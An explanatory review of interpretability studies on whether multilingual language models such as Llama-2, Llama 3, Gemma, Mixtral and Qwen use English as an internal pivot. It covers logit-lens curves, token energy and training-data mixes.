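# Do Multilingual Language Models Work Through English? Evidence Across Model Families

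## How a multilingual language model is read from the inside

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers set its billions of internal numbers by having it make such predictions over trillions of words, a stage called pretraining. For most well-known models, most of those words are English, yet the models can also answer in French, Chinese, Arabic and many other languages. How they do so is an open question in interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks. A popular answer is that they work in English internally and translate at the last moment. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and found that they could read the right answer in English from the middle layers before it appeared in the requested language.

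According to *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025), Meta tuned the later Llama 3 for safety in eight languages, far fewer than its users speak. Whether this training also works in other languages may depend on how much of the model's internal processing the languages share.

### From tokens to a prediction

A model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words, word fragments or single bytes from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Words in some languages are split into several tokens more often than words in others. In the word list that Wendler and colleagues used, every Chinese word was a single token by design, but only 55% of the French words were, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The model has to build the other words from several tokens, which makes it harder to measure a word's probability.

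Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers: 4,096 of them in the smallest Llama-2 and 8,192 in the largest. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 and 80 respectively). A layer does not replace the vector. It computes an update from the vectors at this position and at all earlier positions, and adds that update to what was there:

h(j) = h(j−1) + update(j)

The running sum is called the residual stream. Its value at a given token position after a given layer is the hidden state, which some papers call a latent.

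After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state h by the unembedding matrix U, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Uh, is a list of scores called logits. Each logit measures how far the hidden state points in the direction of one token. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

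P(token t) = e^z(t) / sum of e^z over all tokens

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and it grows exponentially with that difference. If the logit for "flower" is two points higher than the logit for its Chinese equivalent, 花, then "flower" is about 7 times as probable. With a five-point difference, it is about 148 times as probable. A modest difference in the model's internal representation can therefore look like near-total dominance on a probability chart.

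The same arithmetic explains why a middle layer can be decoded. Hidden states have the same length throughout the model, so U can be applied to any of them. Each layer adds an update, so the final hidden state is the starting vector plus every update, and a middle-layer state is a partial sum of that total. The addition is not exact, because the model also rescales hidden states before applying U. If later layers mostly build on the earlier updates rather than cancel them, the partial sum already points some way towards the answer. This is not guaranteed, because pretraining scores only the final prediction. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, caution that the unembedding matrix may not be meaningful in the earlier layers.

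### Reading hidden states and swapping them

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle-layer hidden state and lists the tokens that score highest. The tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer. To identify a language, researchers use prompts with one correct answer and compare the probabilities of its English, Chinese or French version. The language with the most probable version is called the latent language, but this is a measurement, and the model need not use that language. The lens can support the claim that a hidden state is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, as measured by the output vocabulary, but it cannot show that later layers use this. The lens also leaves out any part of the hidden state that is orthogonal to the rows of the unembedding matrix, which may contain information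 about context or the language required for the answer.

Activation patching is an intervention in which a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the hidden state after a chosen layer from the first run into the second, and lets the second run finish. Suppose the first prompt calls for the Chinese word for "flower" and the second for the Italian word for "book". If the output is the Italian for "flower", the copied state determined the concept but not the language. If it is the Chinese for "book", the state determined the language but not the concept. The Chinese for "flower" means that it determined both, and an unchanged answer means that it determined neither. Repeating the swap at every layer shows where in the model the concept and the language are each determined. This supports causal claims but does not show which language, if any, the copied state resembles. The copied state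 may also be one that the second run would never have produced by itself. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, raise the same concern about steering, a related method in which the researcher adds a vector to hidden states to push the output towards a topic or a language.

### Three rival accounts

According to the translation account, the model translates a non-English prompt into English, finds the answer in English and translates it back. This strategy is known to help when a model follows it in its written output. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 school maths problems in eleven languages. Its average score rose from 62.0% to 66.2% when they had it write its reasoning in English instead of the language of the question. This result concerns only the text the model writes,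 so it doesn't establish whether the hidden states also work through English.

If the model internally produces an answer in English and then translates it, decoding the middle layers should reveal an English word whatever the source and target languages. The hidden state there should also be about as close to the output vocabulary as it is at the end, because the English answer would already be complete. Patching should give the receiving run an English word to translate, so distinctions that English does not make should be lost. For example, German distinguishes *wissen* from *kennen*, but English uses "know" for both, so a patched "know" could not preserve the difference. A model trained on little English should not have this intermediate step, unless it uses its main training language instead.

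Wendler and colleagues prefer another reading, the concept-space account, in which the middle layers represent meaning independently of any one language. English words merely lie closest to those representations because the model saw so much English. English is then a semantic pivot rather than a lexical one. Decoding the middle layers would still rank the English word first, so the rise and fall of English probability across the layers cannot by itself distinguish this account from translation. But if the concept-space account is right, most of the rest of the hidden state should point in directions that do not affect the unembedding matrix's output.

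The concept-space account predicts that patching can change the concept and the output language independently. It also predicts that patching in a hidden state averaged over prompts in several languages will work about as well as using a state from one language, since the average preserves what the languages have in common. The translation account also allows both results. Distinctions that English doesn't make are a better test, because a concept space could preserve the difference between the German verbs *wissen* and *kennen*, which both translate as "know". In a model trained on little English, the shared space should still exist, but its bias towards English should be weaker or replaced by a bias towards another language.

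In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that there are several latent languages, and that which one appears depends on the training mix and the task. They distinguish continued-pretraining models, which are English-centric models trained further on text in another language, from balanced models, which are trained on comparable amounts of two or more languages from the start. On this account, a balanced Japanese-English model should decode into Japanese for a Japanese prompt, and a continued-pretraining model into a mixture. In translation, the latent language should shift from one resembling the source to one resembling the target. If concepts are tied to particular languages, patching should work best between related languages, and averaging over distant ones should make it work less well. English should play only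 a small part in a model trained on little English text. Visible reasoning again offers a loose parallel. Takase and Honda found that LLM-jp-3.1, a Japanese model, averaged 49.2% on the maths problems when it reasoned in Japanese and 43.7% in English.

The literature does not always make these distinctions. Schut and colleagues contrast a space centred on English (or on whichever language dominates pretraining) with a language-agnostic space and with one that depends on the input language. They favour the English-centred option, but it covers both translation through English words and a concept space that leans strongly towards English, so evidence for it may not distinguish between those two. Part of the English found inside a model may also come from the measuring tool. Bayazit and colleagues point out that latent language is inferred, with no ground truth to check it against.

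### The models and their training mixes

All three accounts make predictions about training data, so testing them requires models whose data differ in known ways, but few developers disclose enough about their data. *MEXA* (2024) says the language distribution of training data is rarely fully documented and treats Llama-2 as the exception. *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) reports searching for the figures for Mistral and Qwen and finding none.

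The disclosures below come from the makers' own reports: *Llama 2* (2023), *Mixtral of Experts* (2024), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, and *Apertus* (2025) by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues. The count for Aya-23 is from Schut and colleagues. Outside estimates are from Takase and Honda unless the table names someone else.

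| Model (maker) | Disclosed by the maker | Outside figure for English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (Meta) | 89.7% English; 8.4% unidentified, partly code | – |
| Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) | Shares not disclosed | – |
| Mixtral (Mistral AI) | Shares not disclosed; larger multilingual share than Mistral 7B | – |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | English share not disclosed; 8% multilingual, 17% code, 25% maths and reasoning, 50% general knowledge | 92.3% |
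| Gemma 2 (Google) | Shares not disclosed | – |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | Shares not disclosed; more multilingual data than Gemma 2 | 74.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 to 3.5 (Alibaba) | Shares not disclosed | 77.7% (Qwen 2.5), 73.4% (Qwen 3) |
| Aya-23 (Cohere) | Shares not disclosed; 23 languages | – |
| Apertus (Swiss public institutions) | About 40% non-English; 1,811 languages | – |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese research consortium) | Corpus public, shares not stated | 45.8% (Zhong and colleagues); 63.4% (Takase and Honda) |

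The outside estimates are rough. Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt, identified the language of each passage, and took the result as a picture of the training data. For Llama-2, where the true figures are public, the two sets of numbers had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. A rank correlation checks whether the languages come in the right order, and says little about whether the percentages are right. LLM-jp-3 shows how far off they can be, with almost 18 points between the two figures for English. (The breakdown in Zhong and colleagues has a flaw of its own: with 48.6% Japanese and 7.4% other languages it adds up to 101.8%.)

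By a rough count, Llama 3.1 saw some thirty times as much non-English text as Llama-2, even though its English percentage in the table is slightly higher. Much of the Llama-2 data not classed as English is unidentified material, and only about 2% of the total is text in an identified language other than English, compared with 8% for Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1's corpus is also far larger, at about 15 trillion tokens according to *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025), compared with two trillion for Llama-2. None of the accounts addresses whether the share or the absolute amount should matter more.

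Bayazit and colleagues work around the missing figures by ranking models on exam-style questions in 44 languages. Llama-2-7B scores 27.7%, Aya-23-8B 40.1%, Llama-3.1-8B 48.9% and Apertus-8B 53.1%. These scores are a usable substitute, but they measure general ability along with language coverage. Aya-23, built for 23 languages, scores below the more English-centric Llama 3.1.

### What it means for the result to replicate

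Saying that the Llama-2 finding "replicates" in another model can mean that the logit lens produces a curve of the same shape, with English rising in the middle layers and then giving way to the target language. Because models have different numbers of layers, the comparison has to use relative depth. For example, layer 30 is near the end of Llama-2-7B but less than halfway through Llama-2-70B.

It can also mean that the causal structure is the same, so that swapping hidden states at comparable depths changes the concept and the output language in the same order. Or it can refer to the degree of English bias, which is how much probability the English word gets and for how many layers.

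Models can match in one of these respects and differ in another. A model might give the English word a peak probability of 10%, where Llama-2 gives it 60%, and still have a curve of the same shape. Another might show no English under the lens but respond to patching just as Llama-2 does, which would count against the translation account and fit a concept space biased differently from Llama-2's. Two models might also match in both shape and degree but produce their curves by different mechanisms, and only an intervention would reveal the difference.

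## The original logit-lens experiments on Llama-2

The idea that language models work in English was already popular when Wendler and colleagues tested it. They quote a 2023 article from ERR News, the English-language site of Estonia's public broadcaster, according to which the machine "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". As far as they knew, nobody had checked this by experiment. They published their results at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where the paper won an Outstanding Paper Award.

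Llama-2 suited the question because its training text is mostly English but still includes a large amount of text in other languages. German makes up only 0.17% of the corpus, or 3.4 billion tokens, and Chinese 0.13%, or 2.6 billion. The team ran the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and read their hidden states with the plain logit lens. They rejected the tuned lens because it is trained to match the final output, which would tend to remove the English they were looking for.

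### Prompts with one right answer

The logit lens produces tokens, and a token often belongs to more than one language. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore designed three tasks with prompts whose next token was obvious and clearly belonged to one language.

The translation prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then gives a fifth French word and breaks off after the opening quotation mark of the answer. Its last two lines are:

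```
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

Here 中文 means "Chinese", *montagne* means "mountain" and *fleur* means "flower", so the correct next token is 花. The prompt contains no English, so if "flower" appears in the middle layers, it must have come from the model. The team built one such prompt for each word and drew its four solved examples at random from the rest of the list.

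The repetition prompt has the same layout but with Chinese on both sides, so the model only has to copy 花 and apparently does not need to understand it. In the cloze task, the model fills in the missing word in a sentence after seeing two solved examples. For "flower", the sentence describes something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift. GPT-4 wrote these sentences in English, and DeepL translated them into the other languages. The cloze task is harder than translation because the model has to work out the concept from a description, without an equivalent word in the prompt.

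The researchers chose words by searching Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words with single-token English translations. They found 139, mostly nouns. They used DeepL to translate these into German, French and Russian, with the cloze sentence as context so that ambiguous words would keep the intended meaning. They dropped every word that shares its first token with its English counterpart, as *photographier* does with "photograph", because the logit lens could not have shown which language the token represented. They also dropped words that DeepL translated differently in isolation and in the sentence. That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

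The filter removed the most words from French, probably because French shares so much vocabulary with English. It excludes *fleur* as a French answer because *fleur* and "flower" both begin with "fl", but *fleur* can still be the word to translate in a prompt that asks for Chinese. The filter makes the measurement cleaner, but it leaves the French words that look least like English, so the experiments cannot show how the model handles words that the two languages have in common.

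### Scoring a word by its first token

Many of the words consist of several tokens, and the lens gives probabilities only for the next one. Wendler and colleagues therefore added up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin the answer:

P(language) = sum of P(next token = t) over all t in Start(w)

In this formula, w is the correct answer in a given language, and Start(w) is the set of vocabulary tokens that could be its first piece, with or without a leading space. For "flower", the set contains "f", "fl" and "flow" without a leading space, and "f", "fl", "flo", "flow" and "flower" with one. For 花, it contains the character itself and the first of the three bytes that encode it, because Llama-2 can also write a character byte by byte. If the lens gives a probability of 0.30 to "flower" with a leading space, 0.05 to "fl" and 0.02 to "f", the score for English is their sum, 0.37.

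The scores for English and Chinese do not have to add up to 1, since the rest of the probability goes to unrelated tokens. The formula also uses only the start of each word. The letter "f" could begin "fire" as easily as "flower", and thousands of other characters share the first byte of 花, so each score is an upper limit on the probability of the word itself. This affects words the model has to build from fragments more than it affects the Chinese list, where every answer has its own token.

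Bayazit and colleagues later applied the same formula to Llama-2-7B and again found English to be a strong competitor to the target language. They caution that other ways of probing the same hidden states show less English.

### English first, Chinese at the end

The main test used 353 prompts to translate a German, French or Russian word into Chinese. All three sizes of Llama-2 showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rose sharply. It then declined while the Chinese word's probability grew slowly, overtook it and climbed steeply in the last five layers. The pattern also appeared in the Chinese cloze task and in translation into German, French and Russian.

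The word in the source language, such as the German word when Llama-2 translates from German into Chinese, had a probability of zero at every layer. This counts against the idea that the latent language in translation shifts from one resembling the source to one resembling the target, at least in a model trained on so little German. It also means that the English in the middle layers is not just general uncertainty about which language to use, because then the language of the prompt should have received some probability too.

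Wendler and colleagues also tracked the entropy of the lens's output, which measures how widely the probability is spread. An entropy of H bits corresponds to a choice among 2^H equally likely tokens, and the maximum for Llama-2's vocabulary is about 15 bits. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the entropy and language of the output change together, and the researchers divide the model's 80 layers into three phases. The table lists their figures for translation into Chinese, along with token energy, a measure of how closely a hidden state aligns with the output vocabulary.

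| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Dominant language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71–80 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

An entropy of 14 bits is equivalent to a choice among about 16,000 equally likely tokens, which is close to no information, while one or two bits is equivalent to a choice among two to four. Entropy drops from the higher level to the lower just as the English word appears, so there is no long stretch of layers where the right concept can be decoded in several languages at once. Entropy then rises slightly while the probability moves from English to Chinese.

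The boundaries are approximate. Robert West, whose laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL did this work, said that Chinese overtakes English in the last four or five layers, somewhat later than layer 71. He gave this estimate in *Does Artificial Intelligence work in English?*, an ETH Board article for a general audience. The curves are also averages over prompts, so an English probability of 50% at some layer could mean that every prompt is at 50%, or that half of them have settled on English and half have not.

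To look beyond the two correct words, the team mapped hidden states and tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model as it translated from German into Chinese. They set the distance between a state and a token to the negative logarithm of the token's probability under the lens, so likely tokens lie close to the state. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the points on a flat surface while roughly preserving these distances. The English and Chinese tokens formed separate clusters, and each prompt's path passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. Middle-layer states therefore seem to favour English tokens as a group, as well as the correct English word. The map uses the same lens probabilities as the curves, so it is not independent evidence.

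### Token energy and the case against literal translation

Wendler and colleagues argued against the translation account, even though all of these results fit it, because of the geometry of the hidden states. The lens measures how far a state points towards each token's vector in the unembedding matrix, but not how much of the state points elsewhere.

Token energy, written E(h) for a hidden state h, fills this gap. If u(t) is the vector for token t, then

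E(h)² = average of cos²(h, u(t)) over all tokens t / average of cos²(u(s), u(t)) over all pairs of tokens s and t

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The numerator therefore measures how closely the hidden state typically aligns with the vocabulary, and the denominator measures how closely the vocabulary typically aligns with itself. A hidden state equal to the vector of an average token would have an energy of about 100%.

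The formula gives the square of the energy, so at an energy of 20%, the average squared cosine between the state and the tokens is 4% of the average between tokens, which is not the same as a fifth of the state being about words. At 30% it is 9%, so the seemingly small rise in the last ten layers more than doubles the average squared cosine.

A hidden state that is only weakly aligned with the token vectors can still give a confident prediction, because the vectors are long. After rescaling, a hidden state in the largest model has a length of about 90.5, the square root of its 8,192 dimensions, and the token vectors have an average length of 1.52. A logit is the product of the two lengths and the cosine, or about 138 times the cosine. If the cosine for "flower" is 0.02 higher than the cosine for 花, its logit is about 2.75 higher, which makes "flower" nearly 16 times as probable.

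Energy stayed low and mostly flat while English dominated, and rose only around layer 70, when Chinese took over. Under the translation account, it should already have been close to its last-layer value in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that most of the hidden state in the middle layers holds something other than the next word, such as the context and the language the prompt calls for, and that the last layers discard whatever the output does not need. They took this as support for the concept-space account.

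The low token energy is good evidence against a middle layer that contains an English word and little else. It is weaker evidence against a model that stores the English word together with the context and the target language, because the additional content would lower the energy too. A model about to translate "flower" into Chinese, for example, would have to keep track of the target language. Token energy also averages over the whole vocabulary, so it cannot show whether a state is close to English words in particular. Even the completed Chinese answer reaches only 30%, so the argument rests on the difference between 20% and 30%, not the much larger one between 20% and 100%.

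The energy level also depends on model size. For translation into Chinese, the plotted values lie roughly between 25% and 30% in the 7-billion-parameter model and between 10% and 20% in the 13-billion-parameter model. The researchers consider the plots for all sizes consistent with their theory, but an energy of 20% does not mean the same thing in every model.

In the largest model, the token vectors span all 8,192 dimensions, so no part of a hidden state is strictly orthogonal to them all, and every part has some effect on the lens's output. But the token vectors vary much more along some directions than others. When the researchers ranked the directions by this variation, the top 25% accounted for half of the total variance and the top 54% for four fifths. A hidden state can therefore keep information in directions that have little effect on the next word.

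### How English can come first without translation

Wendler and colleagues propose a function for each phase. In layers 1 to 40, they suggest, the model assembles words from their tokens and combines them into larger units of meaning. It is not yet predicting the next token, which would explain the high entropy. In layers 41 to 70, the hidden state represents a concept and lies close to all the words that can express that concept, including synonyms and translations, with the English words closest. In layers 71 to 80, the model turns the concept into a word of the target language.

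They illustrate this with a sphere on which one axis stands for language, one for the concept and one for everything else. Two axes are enough to do the arithmetic. Let the first number in each vector be its concept component and the second its language component, where positive values lean towards Chinese and negative values towards English. Give the two words these vectors:

- "flower" = (0.9, −0.3)
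- 花 = (0.6, 0.8)

Both vectors have a length of about 1, so neither has an advantage from its length. The English vector points more directly along the concept axis, and this closer alignment represents the effect of the large amount of English training text.

Suppose the middle layers have worked out that the answer is the concept of a flower and have done nothing yet about language. The hidden state is (5, 0). Its logits are:

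- "flower": 5 × 0.9 + 0 × (−0.3) = 4.5
- 花: 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.0

The difference is 1.5, and e^1.5 is about 4.5, so the lens favours English by 4.5 to 1. The later layers then add 3 along the language axis, because the prompt asks for Chinese. The state becomes (5, 3):

- "flower": 5 × 0.9 + 3 × (−0.3) = 3.6
- 花: 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 5.4

Now the difference is 1.8 in favour of Chinese, or odds of about 6 to 1. The lens has decoded English first and then Chinese, although the language component started at zero and moved only towards Chinese.

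The intermediate steps also resemble the measured curves. At (5, 1) the state has already moved towards Chinese, but the lens still ranks "flower" higher, by about 1.5 to 1. The Chinese word ranks first only when the language component passes 1.4. English can therefore stay ahead for several layers after the model has begun to move towards the target language.

Literal translation would look much the same through the lens. Suppose the middle layers write the English word into the hidden state by adding five times the vector for "flower". The state is then (4.5, −1.5), and the lens favours English by about 20 to 1. Later layers would have to cancel the −1.5 before they could add the Chinese component. Only literal translation leaves an English component to cancel, but both processes give English first and Chinese last. The size of the ratio does not distinguish them either, because a stronger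 concept component would raise the first ratio from 4.5. A state of (10, 0), for example, also gives 20 to 1.

A third axis illustrates the role of token energy. Suppose both words are zero on this axis and the hidden state uses it to store the context, so that the state is (5, 0, 10). The logits do not change (though in the real model, rescaling would shrink them somewhat), and "flower" still leads by 4.5 to 1. But the cosine between the state and the vector for "flower" drops from 0.95 to 0.42. In layers 41 to 70, the researchers found this same combination of a clear preference for an English word and a state that mostly points elsewhere.

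The example shows only that such a mechanism is possible. Its coordinates are invented, and the researchers acknowledge that they understand little about how the concept space is structured in its original 8,192 dimensions. Their experiments also observed the model without changing anything inside it, so they could not test whether later layers use the tilt toward English.

That question has practical consequences. In the article for the ETH Board, West warned that developers who feed a model English and translate its output back lose any nuance that English cannot express. A concept space that merely leans towards English might lose less. For future work, the team suggested drawing on psychological research into concepts that carry different emotional associations in different languages, and into words that cover two concepts in one language but not in another.

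### The exceptions: copying Chinese, and Estonian

Even the repetition task produced an English phase in German, French and Russian, though it was less pronounced. This is odd if copying is purely mechanical. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model first has to recognise that the task is to copy, and can do so only in the concept space, where English words are nearest.

Chinese was the exception. When the model had to copy a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose together with that of its English equivalent, or even faster. The researchers suspect that tokenization is the reason, since all of the Chinese words are single tokens and many of the words in other languages are not. They argue that the model may rely less on a detour through English when a language has its own token for a word.

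Their own test of Estonian fits this explanation poorly. Estonian makes up less than 0.005% of the training data, the cutoff below which Meta did not list languages, and only one of the 99 Estonian words in the test is a single token. If whole-word tokens shortened the detour, Estonian should have had the longest one. But when Llama-2-7B copied Estonian words, it behaved much as it did with Chinese, and the Estonian word overtook the English one in the middle layers. Bayazit and colleagues point out that copying can rely on a word form already present in the prompt. Perhaps the model copies the form of an Estonian word because it has learned too little Estonian to connect the word to a concept, but that would not explain the Chinese result, and neither team tested it.

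When the model translated into Estonian, the usual pattern returned, with the middle layers favouring the correct English word and the Estonian word appearing only in the final layers. The model answered correctly much less often than in the four main languages, so the English phase does not depend on the model being good at the target language.

Llama-2-7B failed the Estonian cloze task, with a success probability of 0% after the last layer. In the middle layers, where the lens decoded English, the probability of the correct Estonian word was slightly above zero. The model could apparently work out some of the answers but lost its limited ability to express them in Estonian by the final layer, although values this small are weak evidence. The test may explain part of the failure. The scoring accepted only one translation per word, and the researchers thought that the result might improve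 if they counted synonyms or used sentences written by people instead of GPT-4.

The answer in each of these tasks is a single word, usually a concrete one, and Wendler and colleagues call the setting toy-like. The results are not direct evidence about longer answers, where grammar and word order matter as well as vocabulary. They also studied only one family of models in detail, although they report consistent results for Mistral-7B in an appendix.

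## Logit-lens results in Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen

The English phase in Llama-2 could be specific to that model family. As a first check, Wendler and colleagues ran their Chinese copying, translation and cloze prompts on Mistral-7B. They describe the resulting curves as consistent with those for Llama-2 and take this as a sign that their findings are universal.

The Mistral result replicates the shape of the curve, but it is weak evidence because it rests on a single figure for one model size and one target language. Mistral AI has not disclosed the mix of languages in its training data, so the result also cannot show how the English bias changes with the share of English text.

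### Llama 3 on ordinary text

The evidence for Llama 3 is stronger, partly because it comes from running text instead of word lists. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) gave the 8-billion-parameter version 1,000 unfinished passages from Chinese Wikipedia. At each layer, they compared the probabilities the logit lens assigned to the next Chinese token and to its English translation. In the early layers, neither probability was above chance. After layer 17, the English token was much more probable than the Chinese one, and it remained more probable until layer 31 of 32.

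The English token therefore becomes the more likely of the two just past the middle of the model, as in Llama-2, and remains so almost to the end, although Llama 3 was trained on far more non-English text. The degree of bias is harder to compare because Wu and colleagues plot average log probabilities, which show which of the two tokens is more likely but not whether either is the lens's top prediction.

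They also measured the language of the lens's whole output. They began by estimating how typical each token is of each language, using its frequency in a large collection of web text. If a token makes up 0.3% of English text and 0.1% of French text and occurs in no other language, it counts as 75% English and 25% French. They then weighted these figures by the lens's probabilities:

P(language | hidden state) = sum over all tokens t of P(language | t) × P(t | hidden state)

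When Llama 3 read Chinese sentences, English dominated the middle layers and Chinese dominated only the last ones. The 70-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. This measure does not check whether the English tokens have the right meaning, but the comparison of translated pairs does.

Wu and colleagues also compared hidden states directly, without using the vocabulary. Using 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, they found that a sentence's hidden state was closer to that of its translation than to that of an unrelated sentence, most clearly in the middle layers. This is evidence for a shared space, regardless of which language's words lie nearest to it. They call this space a semantic hub, after a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from the different senses.

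English words appear even when the input is not in a human language. When Llama 3 has to complete a sum such as "4=1+", the logit lens gives the word "three" about the same probability as the digit 3 until around layer 25. The model has a token for the digit, so a gap in its vocabulary cannot explain the English word. When Llama-2 processes a list of values in Python code, the lens shows that the middle layers give "and" a higher probability after a comma than the next value. These results are consistent with a concept space in which English words lie close to many kinds of meaning, but they do not rule out that the models pass through the English words themselves.

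### Four models writing whole sentences

Schut and colleagues extended the test to open-ended writing. They had Gemma-2-27B, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B generate 720 sentences each, applied the lens at every word, and collected the English words it decoded from the model's layers. They then used GPT-4o to choose the English word closest in meaning to the one the model wrote and grade the match from 1 to 5. They counted a word as selected in English if the match scored 4 (a close synonym) or 5 (an exact translation). The researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand.

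This procedure records only whether an English equivalent appears, not how probable it is or in how many layers it ranks first. The matching is also fairly lenient. Under the instructions given to GPT-4o, "how" counts as a match for the Dutch *waarop* ("on which") and "turned" for *bleek* ("turned out"), though "vessel" does not count for *vaas* ("vase"). The table gives the share of words with an English match, and each figure has a margin of about one percentage point.

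| Model | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

The presence of English therefore replicates in all four models, on a task much closer to ordinary use than translating single words. However, a 70% match rate is not comparable with a 70% probability for the English word in Llama-2, because one layer is enough for a match. Models with more layers also have more chances of an accidental match, but this probably does not explain the ranking, since Llama-3.1-70B has the most layers of the four and the second-lowest match rate.

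Words spelled the same in both languages inflate some of the figures. For example, "water" is both English and Dutch, so the lens cannot show whether the decoded word is English or Dutch. Schut and colleagues mark these words separately in their charts. Mandarin is a cleaner test because it shares no spellings with English, and its match rates still range from 41% to 71%. In Gemma and Mixtral, they are about as high as the rates for Dutch.

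Across the generated sentences, the lens often decoded an English equivalent for nouns and verbs, but rarely for prepositions, articles and conjunctions in Llama 3.1 and Aya-23. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens decoded "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model wrote *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but it decoded no English equivalent for *du* ("of the") or *le* ("the"). In a Dutch sentence about people growing their own food, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote the verb *kweken*.

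If a model composed a full English sentence and then translated it, function words should also appear in English. Their absence is evidence against that account, but the model could still look up only the content words in English. Another, simpler explanation is that function words are harder to match because they often have no fixed equivalent. For example, the choice between *le* and *la* depends on the gender of the French noun, which English does not mark. Since the Llama-2 word list consisted mostly of nouns, the original result may overstate how much English appears when the model processes ordinary sentences.

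However, function words sometimes appear in English too. In an English-to-Nynorsk setting (Nynorsk is one of the two written standards of Norwegian), *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found that English function words held 47% of the lens's probability at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. The English source may have contributed to the high share at layer 22, since the prompts for the French and Dutch sentences contained no English.

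### Training mix or model size?

One of two explanations Schut and colleagues offer for the differences between models is that models with more languages in their training data rely less on English. They list 23 training languages for Aya-23, eight for Llama 3.1, five for Mixtral and one for Gemma 2, and the average match rate rises in that order, from Aya-23 to Gemma 2. With only four models, this order would arise by chance one time in 24.

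The pattern does not hold within a model. Llama 3.1's list of supported languages includes French and German but not Dutch or Mandarin, yet the model shows slightly more English in French and German (57% and 58%) than in Dutch and Mandarin (51% and 55%). Mixtral's list splits the four languages in the same way, and its averages are 67% for French and German and 69% for Dutch and Mandarin. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the training mix does not explain the gap between the two models in French and German, which both models cover well. The lists are a crude guide to the training data, which usually includes languages that a model's maker does not officially support. Still, if training on a language reduces the English phase, the effect seems to apply to the whole model rather than to that language alone.

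The tokenizer, which Wendler and colleagues suspected of affecting the detour through English, does not explain the ranking either. On Schut and colleagues' word list, Gemma uses the fewest tokens per word in all four languages, averaging between 1.4 and 1.6, yet it has the highest English match rate. Mixtral averages 3.5 tokens per Mandarin word and Gemma only 1.4, but their match rates for Mandarin are almost the same.

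The other explanation is that smaller models have less room for separate representations of each language and therefore share more. Schut and colleagues count Mixtral-8x22B as smaller than Llama-3.1-70B, but Mixtral uses fewer parameters only per token and stores more in total. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and sends each token to only a few of them. If sharing depends on the room for separate representations, the total seems to be the relevant figure, and Mixtral should show less English than Llama, not more.

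A model with separate blocks does not necessarily use them to keep languages apart. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports that mixture-of-experts models send different languages to different blocks in the early and late layers but to similar blocks in the middle layers. The models perform better in languages whose middle-layer routing is closer to that of English.

Aya-23-35B is the clearest counterexample to the size explanation, because it is half the size of Llama-3.1-70B but shows less English. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues find in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* that even the 8-billion-parameter Aya-23 draws on several related languages when it translates, which also suggests that the training mix matters more than size. But the four models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size or training mix.

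### Larger models and the language of the prompt

Comparing different sizes within one family is a better test of scale. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, did this with Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 3, 7 and 32 billion. They used three sets of multiple-choice questions, the largest of which covers 122 languages. At every fourth layer they decoded the probability of each answer's full text, both in the language of the question and in English, and computed

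log ratio = log (P(answers in the question's language) / P(answers in English))

A positive value means that the hidden state is closer to the question's language, and a negative one that it is closer to English.

The two smaller Gemma models and the smallest Qwen followed the familiar pattern of starting near the question's language, moving towards English in the middle layers and returning at the end. The larger models leaned more towards the question's language. In Gemma 2 27B, the question's language was ahead of English from layer 22 onward, about halfway through the model. Qwen 2.5 showed a similar trend at 7 and 32 billion parameters.

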